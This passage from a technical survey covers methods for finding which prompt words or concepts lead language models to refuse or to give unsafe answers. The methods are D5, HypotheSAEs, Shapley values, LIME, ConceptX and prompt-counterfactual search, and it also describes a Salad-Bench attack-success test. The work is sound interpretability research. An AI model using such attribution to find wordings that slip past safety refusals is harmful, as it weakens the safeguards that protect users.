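To find candidate triggers for harmful answers, researchers can compare harmful requests that got an unsafe answer ($A$) with harmful requests that the model refused ($B$). To find candidate triggers for over-refusal, they can compare harmless requests that the model refused ($A$) with harmless requests that it answered ($B$). These comparisons are more informative than putting all prompts with unsafe responses in $A$ and all prompts with safe responses in $B$. If $B$ contains everyday questions, the best description will probably be something like "asks for help with a crime", which only separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

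A concept's $V$ can differ from the amount by which the unsafe rate rises when the concept is present. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 harmful requests get an unsafe response, and that a description is true of 20 of those 50 and 95 of the other 950. Then $V$ is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30, but the unsafe rate is 17% when the description is true (20 of 115) and 3% when it isn't (30 of 885), a difference of 14 points.

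Zhong and colleagues tested D5 on pairs of text sets they had built to differ in two ways, one relevant to the stated goal and one more obvious but irrelevant. The best version, which used GPT-4 to propose descriptions, found the relevant difference in 27% of cases. Without the stated goal and the checking step, this fell to 5%. Newer models would probably do better, but the checking step would still matter because proposing a plausible difference is much easier than finding a true one.

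The checker also estimated larger differences than human raters did. For "mentions lack of legroom", the checker's estimate of $V$ was 0.38, while human raters' answers gave 0.16. All five examples the paper describes in detail show a gap in the same direction. Some of the gap is a selection effect, because the system chose descriptions with high scores on one half of the data and people rated texts from the other half. D5 also produces overlapping descriptions, such as one about "rude and unprofessional" staff and another about staff who were "rude and unhelpful", which a researcher should merge before counting findings.

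### Generating hypotheses from sparse features

A language model that proposes differences can read only a limited number of texts at once. Movva and colleagues' method, HypotheSAEs, uses the whole dataset to select features and needs a language model only to describe and check them. It starts with an embedding $x$ of each text. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, turns each embedding into a list of features $z$, most of which are zero, and then tries to reconstruct the embedding from them:

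$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc})), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

The network learns $W$ and $b$ by minimising the reconstruction error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$. TopK keeps the $K$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Because the network can use only a few features for each text, each feature often comes to represent one recognisable concept.

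HypotheSAEs then fits a regression that predicts the outcome from the features, with a penalty that reduces most coefficients to zero. Researchers adjust the penalty until the desired number of features remains. For each remaining feature, GPT-4o is given texts on which the feature is strongly or weakly active and writes several phrases that might distinguish them. GPT-4o-mini checks these phrases on 200 texts, and the method keeps the one that best matches the feature. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a stricter check, in which a model is given only the phrase and predicts which tokens in a new text activate the feature.

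A feature may predict refusals well even though its phrase does not. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on this loss. Let $S(Z)$ be the difference in the average outcome between texts on which the feature is active and the rest, and let $S(\hat{Z})$ be the same difference for texts that do and don't fit the phrase. For outcomes between 0 and 1,

$$S(\hat{Z}) \ge S(Z) - \delta, \qquad \delta = \frac{1 - \min(\text{precision}, \text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[\hat{Z}=0],\, \Pr[Z=0])}$$

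Precision is how often the feature is active when the phrase fits, and recall is how often the phrase fits when the feature is active. Suppose the feature is active on 5% of prompts, the phrase fits 5%, and the refusal rate is 30 percentage points higher when the feature is active. If precision and recall are both 90%, $\delta$ is about 0.105, and the refusal rates of prompts that fit the phrase and prompts that don't must differ by at least 19 points. If both are 50%, $\delta$ exceeds 0.5 and the formula no longer guarantees any difference.

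Movva and colleagues tested HypotheSAEs on news headlines, restaurant reviews and congressional speeches, with 20 phrases for each. On held-out texts, 45 of the 60 phrases significantly predicted the outcome when they tested all 20 for a dataset together. The best of three other methods produced 24 such phrases. Finding phrases for the speeches took 18 minutes and cost $1.29. However, the phrases were often slightly wrong in scope. On Wikipedia articles with known categories, HypotheSAEs produced "is about a New York State Route" when the correct category was roads in the northeastern United States.

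To apply HypotheSAEs to safety, researchers would use the judge's label for each response as the outcome. The features come from a separate embedding model, so they describe the prompts but don't show how the model under study processes them. Research on refusal mechanisms examines that processing using sparse features from a model's own hidden states.

Two autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features, as Paulo and Belrose report in a paper that *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites. A concept's absence from one autoencoder's features is therefore weak evidence that the concept doesn't matter.

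Peng and colleagues argue that this unreliability is tolerable when researchers are looking for new concepts. They accept that sparse features do poorly when the concept is already known. In one evaluation with 113 classification tasks, such as recognising basketball players' names, classifiers that used sparse features did no better than those that used the model's hidden states directly. But classifiers for known concepts can't be used to find new ones. Once researchers have found a concept through a feature, they can have a person or a language model label the prompts for it and then ignore the feature. Peng and Movva also developed HypotheSAEs, so they aren't neutral, but the advice is sound and lets researchers catch a bad feature before they rely on it.

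### Applications to safety data

Several projects have applied sparse features to safety data, mostly to describe responses. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analysed seven datasets of people's preferences between chatbot answers. On LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots, people tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic answers. This could help explain why training on such votes would make a model less safe, but it doesn't identify which prompts lead the trained model to give harmful answers.

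*SAFER* (2025) uses sparse features from a reward model, which scores responses during training, to find preference data that affect safety. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares the responses of different chatbots. One of its feature descriptions covers polite offers of further help that may follow "explaining limitations or declining a request". A difference in this feature could come from politeness or from refusals, so researchers would have to separate the two before using it as a safety outcome. Descriptions of prompts can also combine two concepts, and such a description can't show which one matters.

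### Why these methods produce candidates

D5 and HypotheSAEs find concepts associated with an outcome, and an association can have many causes. In the congressional speeches, for example, the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" predicted that the speaker was a Republican. Republicans controlled Congress at the time, and the majority party handles more procedural business, so the phrase probably reflects the speaker's role more than the party's views. In safety data, a phrase could predict refusals because it is common in one benchmark, or predict unsafe labels because it confuses the judge. Neither method can distinguish these cases from a concept that causes the model's response.

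Randomised data alone don't show which concept caused an effect. Movva and colleagues' headlines came from experiments in which a website randomly showed readers different headlines for the same article. Apart from chance, any difference in clicks was therefore caused by the difference in headlines. But headlines that mention surprise may also be longer or more personal, so the experiment doesn't show that surprise itself caused the clicks. Similarly, if two prompts differ in several ways, sending both to the model many times doesn't show which difference changed its responses.

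*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends HypotheSAEs to select features that still predict the outcome after accounting for variables the researcher names. For refusals, these could include the prompt's source, length and harm category. This should remove many false candidates, such as words that are common in only one benchmark. The method can't adjust for variables the researcher didn't record, and it doesn't edit the prompts.

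Large searches also produce false candidates by chance. If 1,000 features have no relationship with refusal, about 50 will still appear significant at the usual 5% level. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) recommends using statistical methods designed for testing many hypotheses at once. Movva and colleagues used a threshold of 0.25%, which is 5% divided by the 20 phrases in each test, and they tested the phrases on texts that were not used in the search. If they had reused the search texts, they would have had to account for every feature in the original search, not just the 20 selected.

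## Scoring concepts within a single prompt

Once researchers have a list of candidate concepts, they can measure how much each one contributed to the model's response to a particular prompt. The simplest method, leave-one-out attribution, removes one concept at a time and records how the response changes. It fails when concepts overlap. Suppose a prompt contains both "kill" and "murder", and either word is enough for a 90% chance of refusal. Removing just one leaves that chance unchanged, so both words score zero, even though the model would answer if both were removed.

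Shapley values solve this problem by testing each concept alongside every combination of the others. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in game theory in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its players. Here the players are concepts, and the winnings are a property of the response, such as the probability of refusal. Under this method, "kill" and "murder" would each score 0.45.

### Shapley values in two prompts

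The Shapley value of concept $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ concepts in the prompt, $S$ is a combination that doesn't include $i$, and $v(S)$ is the probability of refusal when the prompt contains only the concepts in $S$. The bracket is the change in that probability from adding $i$. The fraction is a weight, and its effect is easier to describe in words: add the concepts to the prompt in a random order, note the change when $i$ arrives, and average over all orders.

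The following invented probabilities are for two prompts, one about killing a process and one about killing a neighbour.

| Words present | Refusal, "process" prompt | Refusal, "neighbour" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| "kill" only | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| "process" or "neighbour" only | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.95 |

With two words, each word's Shapley value is the average of its effects on the refusal probability when added first and when added second. In the first prompt, "kill" raises the probability by 0.6 if added first and by 0.1 if added after "process", so its value is (0.6 + 0.1) / 2 = +0.35. "Process" has no effect if added first but lowers the probability from 0.6 to 0.1 if added second, so its value is (0 − 0.5) / 2 = −0.25. In the second prompt, "kill" gets (0.6 + 0.95) / 2 = +0.775 and "neighbour" gets (0 + 0.35) / 2 = +0.175.

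The same word therefore scores more than twice as high in one prompt as in the other. Both scores are correct, because "process" makes "kill" harmless and "neighbour" doesn't. An average score for "kill" would depend on which prompts were included. A high score also doesn't mean that the model is likely to refuse, since "kill" scores +0.35 in a prompt that the model answers 90% of the time.

*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) applies Shapley values to language models and lists three rules that the values satisfy when the model's output is fixed. The scores add up to the difference in output between the full prompt and the empty one, concepts with identical effects get identical scores, and a concept that never changes the output gets zero. Leave-one-out attribution breaks the first rule. In the neighbour prompt, it gives "kill" 0.95 and "neighbour" 0.35, which add up to 1.3, although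 a probability cannot exceed 1. *Shapley in Context* (2026), which studies financial text, argues that a version of the Shapley value with a fixed baseline for absent features also supports comparing one feature across models.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, takes another route. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, describe it as fitting a simple, interpretable model around one prediction. For text, LIME deletes random sets of words, records the output each time, and fits a linear formula to the results. Versions closer to the original prompt count for more, and each word's coefficient is its attribution. Suppose the full prompt has a weight of 1, the versions with one word have 0.5 and the version with neither has 0.25. The three methods then give these scores:

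| Word | Leave-one-out | LIME | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| "kill" (with "process") | +0.10 | +0.27 | +0.35 |
| "process" | −0.50 | −0.33 | −0.25 |
| "kill" (with "neighbour") | +0.95 | +0.83 | +0.775 |
| "neighbour" | +0.35 | +0.23 | +0.175 |

All the scores for a prompt are calculated from the same four probabilities. The methods differ only in how much weight they give to versions of the prompt that are very unlike the original. Leave-one-out attribution does not use the probability of 0.6 when scoring "kill", whereas the Shapley value gives it as much weight as the probability for the full prompt.

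### Random responses and cost

These examples use exact probabilities, but a single response is either a refusal or not. If a researcher collects one response to each version of the "process" prompt, the score for "kill" will be 0 about 36% of the time, 0.5 about 58% of the time and 1 about 6% of the time, but never 0.35.

Naudot and colleagues prove that random responses can also stop the scores from adding up. The calculation uses each combination of words more than once, sometimes with a plus sign and sometimes a minus sign, and two separate responses to the same combination may not cancel. Storing the first response and reusing it makes the scores add up again, but it doesn't make them more accurate. The scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 for "kill" can all come from stored responses, with the scores adding up exactly each time. Collecting more responses does improve accuracy, and with 100 for each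 version the standard error of the score falls to about 0.03.

The rule that a concept without influence scores zero also becomes weaker, because it applies only when all the measured differences are zero. Random variation makes that unlikely even for a word that does nothing, so researchers need an interval around each score before they can say that a word with a small score had any effect.

The other difficulty is the number of responses needed. A prompt with $n$ concepts has $2^n$ combinations, which is 1,024 for ten concepts and over a million for twenty. At 100 responses per combination, explaining one prompt with ten concepts would take 102,400 responses. Naudot and colleagues propose a version that needs fewer responses because it applies the formula to a few neighbouring concepts at a time and leaves the rest of the prompt in place. A window of one concept gives leave-one-out attribution,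 and a window as long as the prompt gives the full Shapley value. Window sizes between these can give different scores to two concepts that have identical effects.

*TokenSHAP* (Goldshmidt and Horovicz, 2024) saves computation by testing a random sample of token combinations. It deletes the tokens outside each combination and compares the new response with the original. The paper reports better agreement with human judgements than earlier methods, but leaves the stability of the scores across models for future research. TokenSHAP also uses much of its computation on words such as "the" and "is", which was one of the reasons for developing ConceptX.

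### How ConceptX works

ConceptX, the method of Amara and colleagues, scores only content words. It works as follows:

1. A language-processing program picks out the content words in the prompt. ConceptX looks them up in ConceptNet, a network of over 8 million nodes joined by 21 million links, and treats the number of links as a measure of how rich a word's meaning is. It can drop words with few links but usually keeps them all.
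2. ConceptX chooses which combinations of words to test. It always includes the combinations that leave out a single word, and it adds a random sample of others if the budget allows.
3. For each combination, it deletes the remaining content words or replaces them. A replacement can be a neutral word chosen by GPT-4o mini or an antonym from ConceptNet. Function words stay in place.
4. The model responds to each altered prompt, and an embedding model converts the responses to lists of numbers.
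5. ConceptX calculates the cosine similarity between each response and a target. This is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The target can be the model's original response, a reference text such as a stereotyped answer, or an aspect such as "harmful".
6. A word's score is the average similarity for combinations that include it, minus the average for those that don't.

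The last step differs from the Shapley formula, and the difference matters when the budget covers only the combinations that leave out one word. In a prompt with two content words where only the first affects the response, deleting the first might lower the similarity to the original response from 1 to 0.4, while deleting the second leaves it at 1. The first word then scores 1 − 0.4 = +0.6, and the second scores 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, even though it has no influence. ConceptX still ranks the two words correctly, which is enough for choosing one to remove, but the negative score doesn't show that the second word pushes the response away from the target.

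### Whether similarity measures harm

A response can be similar to the word "harmful" without being harmful. A refusal might call the request harmful and dangerous, while dangerous instructions might read like a recipe. If the embedding model places the refusal closer to "harmful" than the instructions, ConceptX will give high scores to the words that made the model refuse.

The safety results don't show a clear benefit from using "harmful" as the target. Amara and colleagues used the scores to choose a word to remove from each prompt, then measured how often the model still gave an unsafe response. With neutral replacements during scoring, the rate was 0.315 when the target was "harmful" and 0.281 when it was the original response. A larger embedding model reversed the order, with rates of 0.262 for "harmful" and 0.280 for the original response, and a measure of harm shouldn't depend this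 much on which embedding model compares the texts.

Using the original response as the target creates a different problem. The highest score goes to the word that does most to preserve that response, whether it was safe or unsafe. If the model refused, that word may have caused the refusal, and removing it could lead to a harmful answer. About 54% of responses in the safety test were safe before any edit. The overall rate shows only the net change, so it could hide some prompts that went from safe to unsafe.

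A more direct approach is to let $v(S)$ be the share of responses that a judge labels as refusals or as unsafe, and to calculate scores separately for each outcome. The combinations and replacements can stay the same. This requires several responses to each altered prompt, and the judge's errors affect the scores, but the scores are based on the outcome that the researcher wants to explain.

### The tests of ConceptX

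Amara and colleagues first tested whether ConceptX identifies words that the model needs. They kept only the highest-scoring words in ordinary instructions, replaced the rest with ellipses, and compared the new response with the original. ConceptX did about as well as TokenSHAP when the prompts kept up to half their words, and clearly better when they kept more. Amara and colleagues suggest that by that point the ConceptX prompts included all the content words, while the TokenSHAP prompts still lacked some.

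The gender test used 240 instructions that could invite stereotyped answers, such as "Describe an ideal CEO", with either "You are a woman" or "You are a man" added. For all three models (Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B and GPT-4o mini), ConceptX ranked the gender word first or second in more than half the cases. TokenSHAP did so in fewer than 10%.

This is less impressive than it looks, because ConceptX ranks only content words. "You are a woman. Describe an ideal CEO." has four, so a random ranking would put "woman" in the top two half the time. The chance is lower for longer instructions. It is also lower for TokenSHAP, which ranks function words too, but TokenSHAP's rate of under 10% still seems worse than guessing.

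Using "woman" or "man" as the target nearly doubled how often ConceptX ranked the gender word first. But a response that mentions women will probably be similar to "woman" even if it contains no stereotype. The test is therefore good evidence that ConceptX can find a word that changes the response, but much weaker evidence that it can find the cause of a biased response. GPT-4o mini gave less weight to gender words than the other models did, which the authors interpret as greater resistance to bias.

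In a third test, the team removed the highest-scoring word from film reviews and measured the change in sentiment. TokenSHAP did better than ConceptX on Gemma (0.333 against 0.297 for ConceptX's best version), probably because words such as "not" and "without" carry a lot of sentiment and ConceptX leaves many of them out. ConceptX was slightly ahead on Mistral. However, a separate sentiment classifier rated the edited reviews, so the results show only whether a word carries sentiment for that classifier, not whether Gemma or Mistral relied on it.

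The safety test, the one most relevant to harmful answers, used 1,113 prompts from the part of the Salad-Bench safety benchmark that contains attempts to get harmful responses. The team removed one word from each prompt or replaced that word with an antonym, sent the edited prompt to Mistral-7B and had a classifier judge the response. The attack success rate is the share of responses the classifier labelled unsafe.

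| How the word was chosen | Attack success after removal | Attack success after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| No change to the prompt | 0.463 | 0.463 |
| At random | 0.383 | 0.348 |
| TokenSHAP | 0.312 | 0.343 |
| ConceptX, best version | 0.242 | 0.308 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.233 | 0.278 |
| No edit, but with a safety reminder | 0.223 | 0.223 |

Removing a random word lowered attack success by 8 percentage points, more than a third of the reduction ConceptX achieved. A drop in unsafe responses is therefore weak evidence that the removed word was a trigger, because damaging the prompt can also cause a drop. The model may misinterpret the damaged prompt, answer a different question or respond with a request for clarification.

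ConceptX's choice lowered the rate by another 14 points, which is better evidence that its scores are informative. But the random baseline could choose words such as "the", while ConceptX could only choose content words. Removing a random content word would be a fairer comparison and would probably lower the rate by more than 8 points.

When the team replaces the word with an antonym instead of removing it, ConceptX's advantage over a random choice shrinks to only 4 points. Many nouns have no antonym, so the procedure inserts a random word for them, and Amara and colleagues suggest that the altered prompt often keeps its harmful intent. They think removal works better because it disrupts the sentence's structure as well as its meaning. If so, part of the improvement in the removal column comes from breaking the sentence.

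When asked to pick the word most responsible for a potentially harmful answer, GPT-4o mini did about as well as ConceptX. The sampling error on each rate is about 2.5 percentage points, so the differences between ConceptX, GPT-4o mini and the safety reminder are too small to mean much without a prompt-by-prompt comparison. GPT-4o mini picked words without seeing how Mistral responded to altered prompts. The test therefore can't show that ConceptX found anything specific to Mistral, because a general sense of which words sound harmful worked about as well.

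Some of the prompts are also ordinary questions, such as what the penalties are for possessing LSD or whether steroids are safe for women. If a method removes "LSD" and the model gives a vague answer about penalties, the test counts the response as safe but doesn't measure the loss of useful information. The results don't show whether the edits made the model less helpful on harmless requests.

### Deleting a word or replacing it

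Every method in this section needs a rule for what replaces an absent word, and that rule changes what the score means. Deletion takes little compute and is easy to reproduce, but it can break the grammar, as it does with "kill" in the Python question. If the model then asks for clarification instead of refusing, "kill" will look like a trigger for refusal, even if the model would refuse just as rarely with "kill" as with any other clear verb.

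Neutral replacements keep the grammar, but neutrality is hard to define. ConceptX prompts GPT-4o mini to avoid synonyms, yet among the examples that Amara and colleagues print, GPT-4o mini replaced "dumb" with "silly" and "usual" with "common". If a replacement keeps most of the meaning, the response will hardly change and the original word will get too low a score. The explanation of one model then depends on another model's word choices. Antonyms avoid that dependence but measure something different, since replacing "kill" with "save" compares two opposite requests.

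The safety results don't show whether deleting or replacing words is better for scoring. Versions of ConceptX that deleted words during scoring led to a lower attack success rate than versions that replaced them with neutral words (0.242 against 0.281). However, the test also removed the chosen word, so it favoured scores based on removal. Grammatical replacements give a more relevant comparison for claims about how a concept works in normal prompts.

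Shilpika and colleagues avoid choosing a single replacement by averaging over all of them. Their score for a token is

$$A = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_{t} P(r \mid p_t)\,P(t \mid \text{rest of } p)}$$

where $r$ is the response, $p$ is the prompt, and $p_t$ is the prompt with token $t$ in the position being scored. The denominator is the average probability of the response over possible tokens, with more weight for tokens that fit the context.

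For example, suppose a model assigns probabilities of 50% to "start", 40% to "stop" and 10% to "kill" as the missing verb in "How do I ___ a Python process?" Suppose also that the probability of a particular refusal is 1% with "start" or "stop" and 10% with "kill". The weighted average is 0.005 + 0.004 + 0.01 = 0.019, so the refusal is about five times as likely with "kill" as it is on average, and the score is log(0.1 / 0.019) ≈ 1.7. A negative score would mean that the refusal is less likely with "kill" than on average.

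This treatment of replacements is more principled than deletion, but it needs the model's token probabilities. Researchers can get these easily for a model they run themselves, but often can't get them from a commercial service. The method also explains only one exact response, although a model can refuse in many different wordings. The team tested it on eight small models with seven prompts, none about safety. The scores seemed to depend on how the models divided words into tokens. For example, "Question" got a high score as one token, while "Passage" got a lower score from models that split it into two.

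Other methods score each generated token separately and add the results. Walker and Ewetz (2025) argue in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* that this misses influence that passes through earlier parts of the response. For instance, "kill" might lead a model to write that the request is violent, and that sentence might then lead to a refusal. Counting only the prompt's direct effect on the refusal would give "kill" too little credit. They trace these intermediate steps and report average improvements in faithfulness of up to 40%. ConceptX avoids this problem because the model writes a complete new response to every altered prompt.

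### Prompt-counterfactual explanations

A prompt-counterfactual explanation gives a set of words rather than a score for each word. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) defines it as a minimal set of prompt elements whose removal moves some measure of the output across a threshold. Minimal means that removing only part of the set would not be enough. The measure has to describe many responses because the same prompt can produce different ones.

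The algorithm first generates several responses to the original prompt, and a classifier labels them. If the measure is above the threshold, the algorithm replaces each word in turn with underscores and generates the same number of responses again. Any word whose replacement brings the measure below the threshold is an explanation. The algorithm then tries combinations of the remaining words, smallest first, until it has found five explanations or 60 seconds have passed. Researchers can replace sentences instead of words, which makes long prompts more manageable.

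The threshold can determine which concepts count as explanations. In the invented "neighbour" prompt, the refusal rate falls from 0.95 to 0 without "kill" and to 0.6 without "neighbour". With a threshold of 0.5, only "kill" is an explanation, but with a threshold of 0.7, "neighbour" is one too. The "process" prompt has a refusal rate of 0.1, so neither threshold produces an explanation, even though "kill" causes all its refusals. A study of rare outcomes therefore needs a low threshold and enough responses to measure small rates.

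Goethals and colleagues give a similar example with the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog". GPT-2's stories had negative sentiment on average. Removing "horrible" made the average positive, but many individual stories were still very negative. If the goal had been to make very negative stories rare, "horrible" might not have counted as an explanation.

#### The toxicity study

For the toxicity study, Goethals and colleagues had two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B, continue each of 1,000 text fragments 100 times. Most fragments never led to toxic text, and OLMo's overall rate was 0.6%. The team selected the fragments that produced toxic text most often and searched for words that, when masked, lowered the rate to about 5 in 100. The published table covers 17 fragments and gives explanations for 8 of them for Llama and 14 for OLMo.

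Most words appeared in only one explanation. The team counts about a dozen per model that appeared in more than one. Many of the repeated words in the table are common, such as "the", "is" and "and", but a few are more specific, such as "Bannon" for Llama and "girl" for OLMo. The explanations don't provide an obvious list of words that consistently lead to toxic text, though there are too few fragments to rule out such words. The models also differed, with one fragment leading to toxic text in 27 of 100 continuations by Llama and 3 of 100 by OLMo.

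The results also call for caution because the search succeeded so easily. It found the maximum of five explanations for all eight of Llama's fragments, including unlikely ones such as "of" and "the". In one fragment, masking "the" reduced the number of toxic continuations from 6 to 0. Random variation can explain some small drops. If a fragment's true rate is 6%, masking a word that has no effect would still give 5 or fewer toxic continuations out of 100 about 44% of the time. But it would give none only about 0.2% of the time, so the underscores may be making toxic text less likely, perhaps because they make the fragment look like a fill-in-the-blank exercise. The search already masks each word once, so reporting all the results, not only the lowest, would help show whether particular words matter, as the random removals do in the ConceptX test.

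The team also tested whether words from the explanations helped find new prompts that lead to toxic text. Prompts based on these words produced toxic text 3.0% of the time, compared with 2.3% for prompts based on any words from the most toxic fragments. With 100 samples per group, the standard error of this difference is about 2 percentage points, so there is no good evidence that the explanations helped.

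A study of political leaning found a larger effect. OLMo wrote news articles from headlines, and a classifier labelled 38.3% of the articles as right-leaning when the headlines were random. The figure was 49.8% for headlines with many of the 20 words most typical of the explanations. Replacing those words with synonyms, such as "Israeli prime minister" for "Netanyahu", lowered it to 31.4%. Since the topics stayed roughly the same, this is fairly good evidence that wording affected the label. However, the articles may have just repeated the new wording, and the classifier may have reacted to that without any change in slant.

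### Comparing the methods

The table is for a prompt with ten words or concepts. The number of responses is the number of versions times the number of samples per version.

| Method | Versions of the prompt | What replaces an absent word | Treatment of random responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 11 | The researcher's choice | Single responses or averages |
| Exact Shapley value | 1,024 | The researcher's choice | Averages, or one stored response per version |
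| LIME | A random sample | Usually nothing | A linear fit to the recorded outputs |
| ConceptX | A limited sample | Nothing, a neutral word or an antonym | One response per version, without random sampling |
| Averaging over tokens | One for each possible token in each position | All possible tokens, by probability | Exact probabilities for one response |
| Prompt-counterfactual search | 11, then combinations | Underscores | 10 or 100 responses per version |

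ConceptX handles randomness by using the most likely response, which takes little compute but can miss a change in the probability of refusal. Prompt-counterfactual searches measure this change but reduce it to whether the rate crossed a threshold. They also can't explain behaviour that doesn't depend on the prompt. If a model gives biased answers whatever the wording, the search finds nothing, which suggests the cause lies in the model itself.

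For refusals or unsafe responses, researchers can use leave-one-out attribution to find the words that seem to matter, then calculate exact Shapley values for only those words. With 20 responses per version, the first step takes 220 responses for a ten-word prompt. If three words seem to matter, the second step takes eight versions, or 800 responses at 100 each. The total is about 1% of the responses needed to calculate exact Shapley values for all ten words. The first step would miss pairs such as "kill" and "murder" when either word is enough for a refusal, so researchers should also test removing words with similar meanings together.

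## Combining scores across prompts, and why the summary can mislead

A global explanation combines the scores from individual prompts, usually by averaging them. There are several ways to average, and they can rank the same concepts differently.

Every score in an average has to measure the same outcome. ConceptX scores can measure different outcomes when the target is the model's original response, because that response may be a refusal for one prompt and a harmful answer for another. Averaging such scores would make two opposite effects look like one strong effect. Suppose, then, that a positive score always means a concept raises the probability of refusal, and a negative score means it lowers that probability. The same formulas work for harmful answers, but those need separate scores and a separate summary.

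### Four summaries of the same scores

Let $\phi_{ic}$ be the score of concept $c$ in prompt $i$, or zero if the prompt doesn't contain the concept. If there are $N$ prompts and $N_c$ of them contain the concept, four common summaries are:

$$\text{signed mean} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\phi_{ic} \qquad\qquad \text{mean absolute score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}|\phi_{ic}|$$

$$\text{conditional mean} = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,c \in i}\phi_{ic} \qquad\qquad \text{top share} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\,|\phi_{ic}| = \max_k |\phi_{ik}|\,\bigr]$$

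The conditional mean uses only prompts that contain the concept. The top share is the fraction of prompts in which the concept has the largest absolute score.

Suppose researchers have scores from 1,000 prompts. Concept A occurs in 400 of them and scores +0.05 each time. Concept B occurs in 10 and scores +0.60 each time. Concept C occurs in 200, scoring +0.30 in half of them and −0.30 in the other half. No prompt contains more than one of these concepts, and every other word scores between −0.10 and +0.10.

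| Summary | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | 0.020 | 0.006 | 0 | A, B, C |
| Mean absolute score | 0.020 | 0.006 | 0.060 | C, A, B |
| Conditional mean | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0 | B, A, C |
| Top share | 0% | 1% | 20% | C, B, A |

The four summaries rank the concepts in four different orders, and each order is correct for some purpose. Suppose each score is the drop in refusal probability from removing the concept. Removing A from all 400 prompts would then prevent about 20 refusals, while removing B from its 10 prompts would prevent 6. A developer who wants fewer refusals overall should start with A. But a user whose prompt contains B has a much better reason to rephrase it, because B raises the chance of refusal by 60 percentage points.

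The signed mean also depends heavily on which prompts the researchers collected, because it equals the conditional mean multiplied by the concept's frequency. If B occurred in 100 prompts instead of 10, its signed mean would be 0.060, three times A's, even though the model was the same.

Concept C does not show up in either the signed mean or the conditional mean. It could be a statement that the user is a nurse, which might make the model refuse fewer questions about drug doses and more questions about patients' records. Removing it would turn about 30 refusals into answers and about 30 answers into refusals, leaving the total number of refusals unchanged. The mean absolute score shows that C matters, but not the direction of its effects. Averaging the two topics separately shows both, with −0.30 for doses and +0.30 for records.

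A drawback of using absolute values is that random errors no longer cancel. Suppose each score has a standard error of 0.1, which is roughly what ten responses per version would give for the two-word Python prompt. A concept that occurs in 400 prompts and has no effect would then get a mean absolute score of about 0.032. Concept A would get 0.036, so the two would be hard to tell apart. Their signed means would still be close to 0 for the concept with no effect and 0.020 for concept A.

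The conditional mean has a similar problem with rare words. If 1,000 words each occur once and have no effect, and the errors in their scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, about 23 of them will score above +0.60 by chance and rank ahead of B. Researchers can deal with this by setting a minimum number of prompts per concept and reporting confidence intervals.

### Submodular pick

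Another approach is to show people a few well-chosen local explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed the submodular pick algorithm for this in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME. The user decides how many explanations to read, and the algorithm looks for texts whose explanations cover the most important words without much repetition.

To do this, it first gives each word $j$ a global importance:

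$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the word's LIME score in text $i$. The coverage of a set of texts is the total importance of every word that appears in at least one of their explanations. Finding the set with the highest coverage is NP-hard, which means that there is no known method that solves every large case quickly. The algorithm therefore adds one text at a time, always choosing the one that increases coverage most. Because each word counts only once, additional texts tend to contribute less and less. Mathematicians call this property submodularity, and it guarantees that the algorithm reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

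Reading a few explanations can reveal problems that accuracy figures don't show. One classifier separating posts about Christianity from posts about atheism was 94% accurate on test data, but an explanation showed that it relied on words such as "Posting". The word is unrelated to either subject, but it appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

Ribeiro and colleagues also simulated users choosing between two classifiers that had almost equal validation accuracy but performed differently on new data. These users chose the better one more often when submodular pick selected the texts they saw than when the texts were random, especially when they saw only a few. This is good evidence that the algorithm helps people notice suspicious words, but it doesn't show that the selected texts represent the model's behaviour as a whole.

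In the 1,000-prompt example, the importances of A, B and C are about 4.5, 2.4 and 7.7. If the user has time for two prompts and the other words don't matter, the algorithm selects one prompt with C and one with A, and leaves out B. The prompt with C shows only one of C's two opposite effects. C then counts as covered, so a prompt that shows the other effect would add nothing to coverage.

### The 2019 test of aggregation formulas

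Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, compared the importance formula in submodular pick, which had received little testing of its own, with two alternatives. They objected that the formula rewards frequency. A word such as "the" can rank highly because it has tiny scores in very many texts.

Their first alternative is the average absolute score over the texts in which a word has a score. This removes the reward for frequency, but it assumes that a word has a similar effect wherever it occurs. Their other alternative, homogeneity-weighted importance, is for finding words that distinguish one class of text from others:

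$$I^{H}_j = \left(1 - \frac{H_j - H_{\min}}{H_{\max} - H_{\min}}\right) I_j, \qquad H_j = -\sum_{c} p_{cj}\log p_{cj}$$

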